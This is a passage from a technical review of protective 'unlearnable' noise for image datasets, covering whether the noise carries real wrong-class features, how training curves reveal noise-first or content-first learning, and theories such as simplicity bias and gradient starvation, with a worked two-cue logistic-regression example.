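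Both kinds of noise fool the surrogate almost every time, but the kind that doesn't transfer to other networks protects the data much less. This is strong evidence that features shared between networks matter for protection. The ordinary noise in this test also protected the data much less than the noise of Fowl and colleagues, which may be partly because Nakkiran used only 10 steps to make it.

The non-transferable noise may also have done so little because it is brittle. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of noise at a limit of 16/255, then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images. With ordinary adversarial noise, 95.1% of the images kept their wrong class. Of the images with Nakkiran's kind, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to their original class. Training with random changes like these could erase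 Nakkiran's kind of noise before the network learned it, whether or not the noise corresponds to a real feature.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how often adversarial noise uses shared features. They compared the outputs of four other networks on an image before and after the attack, and divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changes the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 means it exploits a quirk of one network. Weak noise often exploited quirks, but above a certain strength most of it changed shared features. Both explanations of adversarial examples are therefore partly right, as Ilyas and colleagues had said was possible in 2019.

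### Relabelling the protected images

If cat images with added noise contain dog features, labeling them "dog" should make them useful for training again. Fowl and colleagues tested this by replacing the true labels of their protected images with the surrogate's predictions. Clean test accuracy rose to 78.98% with the surrogate's top prediction as the label, and to 75.69% with its full list of probabilities. They conclude that the images contain "useful semantic content, just with the 'wrong' labels".

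This is the best single piece of evidence for the rival explanation. An arbitrary pattern that appears only in the training images could not help a network recognize clean dogs, whatever label the pattern had. The visible content also conflicted with the new labels, because the network had to learn "dog" from pictures of cats.

However, the new labels come from a network already trained on the classes, and they may pass on some of what it learned. Wallace (2019) raised this objection to the earlier experiment in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network on a completely mislabelled set of *unaltered* images, and the network still classified the original test set well. Engstrom and colleagues explain this result with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on that label learns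 the same association, which often holds for real frogs. They add that this supports their view, since the first network could pass on useful features only if it had learned some.

For protected images, the objection is more serious, because the useful information might be in the labels instead of the noise. In a control that Fowl and colleagues ran with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy was only about 30%. Labels from a trained network therefore probably explain some of the 79%, but not most of it.

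Fowl and colleagues also found that noise made with an adversarially trained surrogate failed to protect the data. This fits the rival explanation, because such a surrogate relies less on fragile features, so its noise should contain fewer of them. But the surrogate is also harder to fool, so the noise may have failed because it was a weaker attack.

### Is it still a shortcut?

Yu and colleagues count error-maximizing noise as a shortcut because a linear classifier can sort nearly all of it by the label of the image. The noise could still contain real features. If every cat image has dog-like noise, that noise predicts "cat" in the training set but not in clean data, which is all that the definition of a shortcut requires. The two explanations imply different errors on clean images. If the noise is just a cue that clean images lack, the model's answers should have little relation to the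 true class, whereas a model that has learned to label dog features "cat" should mistake clean dogs for cats. The evidence from confused classes and relabelling favours wrong-class features.

Ye and colleagues distinguish error-maximizing noise from other kinds by its "unlearnable distance", which reflects how sharply the training loss responds to small changes in the weights. A value of 1 means the same response as with clean data. On CIFAR-10, they found low values for most noise but a high one for error-maximizing noise. They take the high value to mean that the network keeps learning throughout training but learns the wrong features, and they class the method as conventional poisoning instead of true unlearnability.

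| Noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 0.187 | 1.573 | 0.011 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 0.157 | 0.818 | 1.430 |
| Error-maximizing | 1.639 | 0.584 | 2.269 |

The first column fits their interpretation, but the other two do not. With a vision transformer, error-maximizing noise has the lowest value of the three. On ImageNet, the one-pixel shortcut and the hypercube patches (1.796) both have values well above 1, although both are shortcuts by design. The measure evidently depends on the network, the dataset and the kind of noise, so it can't identify which noise is a shortcut.

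*Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that stronger and more transferable adversarial attacks did not make stronger protective noise. This is awkward for the rival explanation, because if shared features accounted for all of the protection, noise that transfers better should protect better. How quickly a network learns the noise seems to matter too, as the shortcut explanation would predict.

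### What "non-semantic" means

Papers on protected data often assume that the noise lacks "semantic" features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) defend a version of that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with many kinds of learning, and they tested features extracted from ordinary classifiers on three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

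On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 in training with labels, but only 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one training method.

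The test may understate how useful these features are. In the non-robust training sets, each picture still looks like its starting image, which has nothing to do with the new label. A method that ignores labels is likely to learn the visible content and drop the faint features, which leaves little for the linear classifier to use. The low ratios show that such methods do not learn these features, but they do not show that the features are unrelated to the class. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2019 that some models might be unable to learn them. Image classifiers are trained with labels, and in that setting the features do predict the class of clean images.

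"Non-semantic" can therefore mean that a pattern has no real relation to the class, or only that people can't see the relation. Hypercube patches are non-semantic in both senses because they come from a random number generator. Dog-like noise on a cat image is non-semantic only in the second sense. An owner who adds it doesn't prevent the network from learning real features of dogs, which the network then associates with the label "cat".

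Even the second sense is a matter of degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because our eyesight is not sharp enough, or because we can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance for most of the images.

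## What happens during training

Researchers record the training loss and the accuracy on clean test images after every epoch to see the order in which a network learns things. Tests on the finished network show only what it responds to. If the loss falls while clean accuracy stays low, the network is probably learning the noise. If both improve together, it is learning content.

### Learning speed and peak accuracy

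In April 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 kinds of protected CIFAR-10 data. They recorded the final clean test accuracy and the peak, the highest accuracy after any epoch. The peak matters to the data's owner because someone who stops training at that epoch gets a model with the peak accuracy.

Learning speed was measured by the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5, which is the loss of a network that gives every correct label a probability of about 61%. In a plot of learning speed against peak accuracy, networks had lower peaks when trained with noise that they learned faster, but no correlation coefficient was reported.

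Final accuracy is much less informative about peak accuracy. With nine of the 25 kinds of noise, the network ended training below 20% accuracy, but its peak accuracy ranged from 24.51% to 70.20%.

The most useful comparison is between class-wise patterns of coloured patches that differ only in patch size. To make each pattern, the owner divides the image into regions of equal size and randomly shifts red, green and blue up or down by 8/255 in each region. The patterns are equally strong because they all change the pixel values by the same amount.

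| Noise | Peak clean accuracy (%) | Final clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 4 patches | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 patches | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 patches | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 patches | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 patches (one per pixel) | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Error-maximizing, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |

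A single patch protects poorly, probably in part because it can take only eight colours, too few to distinguish ten classes. Four patches allow 4,096 patterns. Beyond 16 patches, peak accuracy rises steadily as the patches get smaller, but final accuracy stays low.

Speed and harm are correlated, but part of the correlation comes from measuring speed by training loss, which also falls when a network learns content. If the noise hardly works, the network lowers the loss mainly by learning content, which takes longer and produces high clean accuracy, so ineffective noise tends to look slow. The patterns with 4 and 1,024 patches avoid this problem because both leave the network near chance at the end of training, so it must have come to rely on the noise in both cases. But random cropping disrupts larger patches less. Speed could be a side effect of this, and the experiment doesn't vary speed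 independently.

The measure is also coarse, because one epoch contains about 390 updates and nearly 85% of the kinds of noise reached the threshold by epoch 10.

The results also depend on the training procedure. All 25 runs used the same optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped to 0.01 at epoch 50. Huang and colleagues had reported that error-minimizing noise kept clean accuracy below 23% throughout training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a peak of about 33% when they made this noise with the same published code. For class-wise random noise, even the final accuracy had varied by tens of percentage points between optimizers and schedules. A peak of 24.51% therefore depends on both the noise and the training procedure, and another schedule might change the ranking.

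### Noise first or content first

The curves show two different orders of learning. With four-patch noise, the network learns the noise before it has learned much content, and clean accuracy never exceeds 24.51%. With pixel-level noise, the network first learns enough content to classify two thirds of clean images correctly, then loses this ability almost completely. Clean accuracy follows a similar course with the 250-step error-maximizing noise, peaking at 57.30% at epoch 8. Stopping training there would give a network seven times as accurate as the final one.

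Four-patch noise is among the first things a network learns, so learning it is not "overfitting" in the usual sense. Overfitting normally starts late, once a network has learned the general patterns and begins to memorize details.

The curve for pixel-level noise contradicts the idea that a network always learns the easiest cue first. A linear classifier can sort class-wise noise perfectly, yet the ResNet-18 learned a good deal of image content before it relied on this noise. The curve also rules out the strongest form of the shortcut explanation for this noise, in which the network learns only the noise.

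Accuracy on clean images later fell from about 67% to 11.64%, so later training must have changed how the network handles content or taught it to treat missing noise as evidence for some class. If the network had only added evidence from the noise to its evidence from the content, accuracy would have stayed at about 67%, because the content of clean images would still have pointed to the right class and the missing noise would have contributed nothing. With error-maximizing noise, accuracy may also fall because clean images contain the features that the network has learned to associate with the wrong labels.

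The curves leave open whether the network has lost the content or has only stopped using it.

### The early window

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with robust error-minimizing noise added. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the training images and the clean test images. Training accuracy then rose sharply while clean test accuracy dropped. They call the period before the drop a "golden window" for learning content. They found the same pattern with two larger networks, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

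A trainer without clean images can easily miss this window. Trainers usually set aside some of the training images and stop when accuracy on them no longer improves, but those images contain the noise too. Zhu, Yu and Gao trained networks on five kinds of protected data and measured 10% to 15% accuracy on clean images, but 99.98% to 100% on protected images they had set aside. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) tested early stopping on another kind of noise, using a tenth of the protected images for validation. The best setting raised clean accuracy by only 4%.

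Dang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the network's second-to-last layer, measuring how tightly its activations cluster by class relative to the gaps between clusters. On protected data, the classes are mixed in the first epochs, then separate into tight clusters as the network comes to rely on the noise.

They used this clustering to control training. When it passes a threshold, the procedure restores the previous epoch's weights and lowers the learning rate, starting with the layers nearest the image. For robust error-minimizing noise, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 21.86% to 82.11%. For the hypercube patches, accuracy rose only from 13.67% to 42.73%. But on clean training data, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 92.41% to 82.43%.

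Another run used the procedure for a while and then returned to ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell again, so a network that has already learned much of the content can still switch to the noise once the procedure stops.

### The layers nearest the image

Dang and colleagues chose to slow learning in the shallow layers, the ones nearest the image, because of an experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, copied its first two blocks into an untrained network, froze them, and trained the rest on protected images. In a second network they did the same with the last two blocks. The network with frozen shallow blocks did better on clean test images. Dang and colleagues conclude that once the shallow layers have learned the noise, they pass misleading signals to the deeper ones.

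This comparison favours content from the start, because the transplanted blocks had already learned from clean versions of the same images. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) largely avoids that problem by using networks pretrained on a different, large dataset. It froze two of a ResNet-18's four blocks and trained the others on protected CIFAR-10 images. The table shows clean test accuracy in percent.

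| Training images | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, blocks 1 and 2 frozen | Pretrained, blocks 3 and 4 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47 | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.25 | 45.76 | 24.83 |
| NTGA noise | 11.83 | 67.12 | 14.57 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 79.27 | 12.41 |

The last two columns can be compared directly because both start from pretrained weights. Freezing the shallow blocks gives higher accuracy for every kind of noise, even though the deeper blocks, which contain more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, can still change. The network evidently has plenty of capacity to learn the noise, but too little of the noise seems to reach its deeper blocks.

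The contrast is largest for autoregressive noise. This is consistent with the noise's cue being a relation between neighbouring pixels, because the deeper blocks receive the image only after the shallow blocks have combined and shrunk it. Accuracy was 33.61% with only the first block frozen and 14.59% with only the second frozen, so one trainable shallow block was enough to learn most of the cue.

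These experiments show that noise usually has to change the shallow layers to be fully effective, but not that the shallow layers learn the noise before the deeper ones. Dang and colleagues also report that on protected data the gradients in a shallow layer soon become very small, and take this as a sign that the layer is trapped. But gradients shrink throughout a network once it fits its training data, so the shallow layer's gradients would become small whichever layers had learned the noise.

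### Distance from the starting weights

A network that learns an easy cue might need to change its weights less than one that learns to recognize objects. Wu and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the weights $\theta$ had moved from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|_F ,$$

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. They compared networks at the moment when training accuracy first reached 90%. Networks trained on the one-pixel shortcut or on error-minimizing noise were much closer to their starting weights than a network trained on clean images.

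A model could also fit the one-pixel data by using the content of the images, but training stops at a solution closer to the initial weights. Wu and colleagues connect this to gradient descent's general tendency to find solutions near its starting point, which is part of the theory of why models favor easy cues.

The measured distance depends partly on learning speed. Networks reach 90% training accuracy much sooner on protected data, so they have made fewer updates by then and have had less opportunity to move. Comparing the distances after equal numbers of updates would help separate the effect of learning speed from other differences in how far the networks move.

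In March 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues measured the length of the path instead. They added up the size of the change in the weights from each epoch to the next:

$$v_T=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|\Delta\theta_i\|_2 .$$

Wu and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between a network's starting and final weights, while Li, Xu and colleagues measured the total length of the path the weights took during training. For networks trained from scratch, this path was much shorter on error-minimizing noise than on clean images. The comparison covers the whole of training, so it isn't affected by stopping one network earlier than the other.

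A pretrained network moved about as far on the noisy images as on clean ones, and it also learned much more of the content. The short path therefore depends on the network as well as the noise. It appears when the network can lower its loss by learning the noise, which leaves little loss to drive further movement.

### Sharpness-aware learnability

The unlearnable distance of Ye and colleagues is based on what they call "sharpness-aware learnability" (SAL). To measure it, they take the weights of one layer, $\theta_l$, and find how much a small change could alter the training loss while all other layers stay fixed:

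$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l,\epsilon,t)=\max_{\|v\|_p\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(\theta_l+v;\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_l;\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}})\big| .$$

Here $v$ is the change to the layer, $\epsilon$ limits its size, $t$ is the epoch and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}$ is the training set. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and search for the worst change in ten steps. A low value means the loss is flat around the current weights. They reason that the layer can then learn little, because moving its weights hardly affects the loss.

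In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, every type of noise except error-maximizing noise gave a lower SAL than clean data in most layers, and SAL fell further as training went on. Wu and colleagues had also found a flatter loss surface after training on the one-pixel shortcut.

Ye and colleagues call a layer's weights "learnable" if their SAL is above a threshold taken from clean training. The unlearnable distance is the count of layers with learnable weights over the course of training, divided by the count for clean data. Error-minimizing noise has an average count of 0.62, compared with 3.32 for clean images, which gives a distance of 0.187.

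Unlearnable distance doesn't track the harm to the network very well. Hypercube patches left the network with 10.23% clean accuracy, compared with 26.52% for error-minimizing noise, but their unlearnable distance was higher, at 0.343.

A low SAL may mostly mean that the network already fits its training data with confidence. With two classes, the loss on an image is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lead of the right class over the wrong one. If a change to the weights reduces this lead from 2 to 1, the loss rises by 0.186. If it reduces the lead from 8 to 7, the loss rises by only 0.0006, about 300 times less. These figures are the same whether the lead came from noise or content. A network that quickly becomes confident by learning the noise will therefore have a low SAL for most of training, so SAL is partly another measure of how fast the network learns.

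### A detour or a shortcut?

Ye and colleagues conclude that training on protected data tends to take "detours rather than shortcuts". They base this on a toy experiment with 5,000 artificial data points in ten classes, where each point has 12 values. They protected the data with a version of the one-pixel method, trained a single linear layer for ten epochs, and recorded its weights every five steps. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the weights varied most, and plotted the path of the weights and the loss along them. The path on protected data first approached the optimum and then moved away from it.

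The cross-entropy loss of a single linear layer is convex, so it has no separate valleys where this model could get trapped. With exact gradients and small enough steps, gradient descent on a convex loss never moves further from a point where the loss is lowest. If the path in the picture did move away from the optimum, that point may not have been the optimum for the protected data. Random variation between batches or the reduction to two dimensions could also have distorted the path. A one-pixel shortcut is a much bigger change here, because it alters one of 12 values instead of one of 1,024 pixels.

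Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that training on protected data does not take a long detour. Li, Xu and colleagues found that training with error-minimizing noise followed a short path, and Wu and colleagues found that networks reached 90% training accuracy close to their initial weights. Ye and colleagues themselves observed that weights change more slowly and by smaller amounts on protected data. They also describe the one-pixel method as providing a shortcut, though they argue more broadly that shortcuts are only one reason why protected data are hard to learn from.

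Even a long path through the space of possible weights would not refute the shortcut explanation, which is about the cue a network uses. After following such a path, a network could still classify images by one pixel.

The word "detour" fits the accuracy curves for some kinds of noise. With pixel-level noise, the network begins to learn a solution based on the images' content and then moves away from it. With four-patch noise, it hardly begins to learn such a solution.

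## Theories of why the easy cue wins

In protected data the noise predicts every label, so even an ideal classifier for that data would use it. That doesn't explain why a network doesn't also learn the content, since it has more than enough weights for both. Three theories published between 2020 and 2023 offer explanations. They are about shortcuts in general, and researchers tested them on artificial data and natural shortcuts, so those tests don't show how well the theories fit protected data.

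### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. It often helps, because simple models tend to work on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that it can also make a network ignore useful features completely.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, and one class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, one cut separates them and the feature is linear. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in slabs along the line, so five slabs need four cuts.

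In one experiment, each data point had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any of the 50 was enough to predict the label. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the data points to see whether the predictions changed. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features had no effect. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they were able to learn them.

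A version with images is closer to protected data. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four large image classifiers learned only the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change the confidence of their predictions. The photographs were learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

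Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less reliable. When the linear feature was 95% predictive and every slab feature was 100% predictive, the networks still used the linear one and scored about 95%.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units. One input is a linear feature, another is a three-slab feature, and the rest are uninformative. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights from these two inputs to a hidden unit have sizes of about

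$$|w_{\text{linear}}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_{\text{slab}}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The first is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$. The theorem still holds when the classes are much closer together on the linear feature, which matters here because protective noise is much fainter than the content.

The three-slab feature probably loses to the linear one because it is harder to start learning. One class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or 1. If −1 and 1 are equally common, the feature averages zero in both classes, so a single weight on it doesn't help separate them. The network has to combine several hidden units to detect distance from zero, and by the time it does, it has already removed most of the loss using the linear feature.

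Measuring simplicity by the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary works less well for protective noise. A linear classifier sorts autoregressive noise less accurately than clean images, but a ResNet-18 learns that noise and neglects the content. Class-wise random noise needs only linear boundaries, yet a VGG-19 mostly ignores it. Simplicity therefore has to be defined relative to the network, which this measure does not do. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers had used partly artificial datasets because they had no general definition of a feature. The paper gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

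### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a model relies on, and gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed it into a broader theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

The mechanism resembles the "nothing to learn" argument, in which an image with a loss near zero hardly changes the weights. Once a quickly learned feature lets the network classify an image confidently, further training on that image teaches the network little about the image's other features. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so more training on it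 won't teach the network chess.

Their formal definition uses the *strength* $s_j$ of a feature $j$ and the trained network's *response* to it, $z_j^*$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the response to $j$:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0 .$$

They proved that this happens for two classes and two features of unequal strength, if the features overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output can be approximated as a linear function of its weights. The features are then fixed from the start, and training only changes how much the network uses each one.

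Pezeshki and colleagues also tried a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalized network still responded to colour but had also learned the shapes. They tuned the penalty using the test data, so the gain may be overstated.

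### A worked example with two cues

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is simple enough to show starvation with a calculator. The labels $y$ are +1 and −1, equally often. The noise cue $n$ is $3y$ in training and 0 at test. The content cue $c$ equals $y$ for 90% of images and $-y$ for the other 10%, both in training and at test. The model has one weight for each cue, and its lead for the right label is

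$$m=y\,(w_n n+w_c c).$$

The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{m})$. With a learning rate of 1, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_n=\mathbb{E}[\,p\,y\,n\,]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta w_c=\mathbb{E}[\,p\,y\,c\,].$$

Both weights start at zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every image. The first step gives

$$w_n=0.5\times3=1.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c=0.5\times(0.9-0.1)=0.4 .$$

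The lead is now $4.5+0.4=4.9$ for images whose content agrees with the label and $4.5-0.4=4.1$ for the rest. The corresponding values of $p$ are 0.0074 and 0.0163, so the second step changes the content weight by only

$$0.9\times0.0074-0.1\times0.0163\approx0.005 .$$

That is about 1/80 of the first step. The content is as informative as before, but hardly any loss is left to reduce.

The effect depends strongly on the size of the noise cue:

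| Size of the noise cue | Noise weight after step 1 | Change in content weight in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.005 |

Training gives a bigger cue a bigger weight. The model then multiplies the cue by that weight, so the cue's contribution to the lead grows with the square of its size. The formal definition also squares the cue's strength.

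The content weight would settle at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, without the noise cue. With the cue, it is only about 0.64 after 1,000 steps and would take more than a billion steps to reach 1.

At test time the noise cue is 0, so the model's score is $0.4c$. The content weight is small but positive, so the model still picks the label that the content indicates and is right 90% of the time. However, it gives that label a probability of only 60%, whereas a model trained without the noise would give 90%. The theorem on gradient starvation similarly proves that the response to the weaker feature shrinks, but it doesn't prove that accuracy falls.

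The output penalty would make matters worse in this example. With the penalty, the ideal lead is the same for every image. The noise cue alone can give every image exactly that lead, while any content weight would make the lead too high for some images and too low for others, so the best content weight is zero. In the coloured digits, colour was sometimes wrong, so the network needed the shapes to correct it. Success on such data doesn't guarantee success on protected images, where the noise is never wrong.

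### From low confidence to low accuracy

A model that uses content only weakly could still answer correctly, so something else must cause its wrong answers. One possible cause is that the weights that detect noise also multiply the pixels of a clean image, which produces a more or less random number.

Suppose the noise cue on clean images is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of exactly 0. (The same random variation in training would leave the first step unchanged.) The score is then $0.4c+1.5n$, and the random part is usually larger than the content part. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Even a linear model can therefore lose most of its advantage over guessing if starvation leaves the content weight too small relative to this random variation.

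Hidden layers may also help the easy cue win, because a network has to build its features before it can use them. In a simple model with one hidden layer, each cue passes through two weights in a row, and its total weight is their product. Each of the two weights changes in proportion to the other, so a total weight that starts small grows slowly at first and then faster. The stronger cue's weight speeds up first and removes the loss before the weaker cue's weight has grown much.

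With every weight starting at 0.1 and very small training steps, the total weights obey

$$\ln\frac{w_c}{0.01}\approx\frac{0.8}{3}\,\ln\frac{w_n}{0.01},$$

as long as the content contributes little to the lead. When the noise weight reaches 1.5, the content weight is only 0.038, a tenth of its value in the linear model. The same calculation for three weights in a row gives 0.0023.

| Hidden layers | Noise weight | Content weight | Test accuracy, noise cue 0 (%) | Test accuracy, noise cue random (%) |
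|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.4 | 90 | 58 |
| One | 1.5 | 0.038 | 90 | 51 |
| Two | 1.5 | 0.0023 | 90 | 50 |

In this toy model, neither hidden layers nor starvation lowers accuracy without interference. With all three present, accuracy drops to chance. Image classifiers also have to assemble content from thousands of pixels with nonlinear units, which probably slows the learning of content further. The toy model can't show whether their inner layers fail to build content features.

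### Predictivity and availability

A network may prefer a cue because it is more reliable or because it is easier to use. The theory of gradient starvation combines these two reasons in its definition of a feature's strength, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is whatever makes a model more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify. They propose that availability has two sources, amplification, which is the size of the feature's signal in the input, and nesting, which is the number of nonlinear layers the signal is hidden behind.

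To measure the effect, they compared a trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}} .$$

Reliance is positive when a model's decisions follow the more available feature more closely than the other. Subtracting the optimal value matters because using a predictive shortcut can be optimal for the training data.

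In experiments with artificial data, linear models had little shortcut bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers increased it. Models with this bias relied on sufficiently available features over more predictive ones. Hermann and colleagues found the same with a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour gave a clue to the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue.

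They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amplifications of two features, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be numbers that rise with their predictivity. A linear network has no availability bias. In a ReLU network, the bias has the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1-a_2),$$

where a positive value means a bias towards the more available feature. For features that are 85% and 90% predictive, $\mu$ is 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive one is favoured once its signal is about 24% stronger. The formula gives only the direction of the bias. In the analysis, the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, which suggests a very weak effect near the starting point, and the experiments used much larger differences in amplification to get a clear bias.

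The result for linear models is consistent with the two-cue example, where a linear model relied heavily on the noise. The noise in that example was 100% predictive and the content 90%, so the best classifier would also rely on the noise. The same holds for protected training data, where the noise is at least as predictive as the content. Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut" for a cue that is more available but *less* predictive, so much of a network's reliance on protective noise is not a bias in their sense.

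Amplification is also an unlikely source of the noise's advantage, since the content changes pixel values far more than the noise does. Nesting is a more plausible source, because a network needs several layers to get from pixels to the shape of a frog but only one or two to detect most protective noise. Amplification and nesting don't fully explain the order of learning, however. Patterns of four patches and of 1,024 patches have the same amplification, and a linear classifier can read both directly, yet a ResNet-18 learns the four-patch pattern before the content and the 1,024-patch pattern after much of the content. Random cropping and the network's filters evidently affect availability too.

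### How network depth changes the harm

These theories suggest that protective noise should harm deeper networks more. Zhu and colleagues tested networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the clean test accuracy in percent. The last column shows results for their own noise, which makes a surrogate's internal features more similar for images of the same class. LeNet-5 is a small, early convolutional network.

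| Network | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Autoregressive | Zhu and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 39.13 | 32.09 | – | – | 36.60 |
| One hidden layer | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 56.75 | 17.82 |
| Two hidden layers | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 62.02 | 14.16 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 73.33 | 10.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 | 9.95 |
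| ResNet-152 | 95.55 | 23.32 | – | – | 9.90 |

Error-minimizing noise lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 63 points more than the linear classifier's, but 55 of those points come from the ResNet-18's higher accuracy after training on clean images. After training on the noisy images, the ResNet-18 is only 8 points less accurate than the linear classifier (24% versus 32%). With this noise, then, a deep network mostly fails to gain the accuracy that its extra layers would normally provide, as expected if the noise removes the loss before the hidden layers learn content.

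The noise in the last column has a larger effect. Accuracy falls from 36.60% with a linear classifier to 17.82% with a single hidden layer, even though the second model should be better at recognizing images. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that one nonlinear layer is enough to create a shortcut bias.

These networks differ in more than depth. Autoregressive noise has no effect on the two small networks with hidden layers, probably because they have no sliding filters to detect it. Error-maximizing noise hardly affects them either. The ResNets are a cleaner comparison because they share a basic design. With error-minimizing noise, going from 18 to 152 layers changes their accuracy by less than a percentage point, so most of the effect of depth has appeared by 18 layers.

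Zhu and colleagues suggest that deep networks suffer more than linear classifiers because small changes to the pixels grow as they pass through the layers. A linear classifier works on the pixels directly, so the limit on the noise also limits how much its input can change. They connect the growth of these changes to a drop in the information shared by the features of clean and noisy images as networks get deeper.

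### Are linear shortcuts enough?

Zhu and colleagues object to the linear form of the shortcut explanation. They ask why, if the noise works because it is a linear cue, linear classifiers keep over 30% accuracy when deep networks can fall to about 10%.

Simplicity bias explains the 32% well. A linear classifier can use only the linear part of the content, which is no simpler for it to learn than the noise. By the reasoning in the two-cue example, the classifier should learn both and keep much of its accuracy. A deep network gets most of its accuracy from more complex features, which a simple cue displaces.

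The objection does succeed against the narrower claim that linear separability alone explains the harm, a claim that autoregressive noise already contradicts. Separability is a property of the noise, but the harm also depends on what the network would otherwise have learned.

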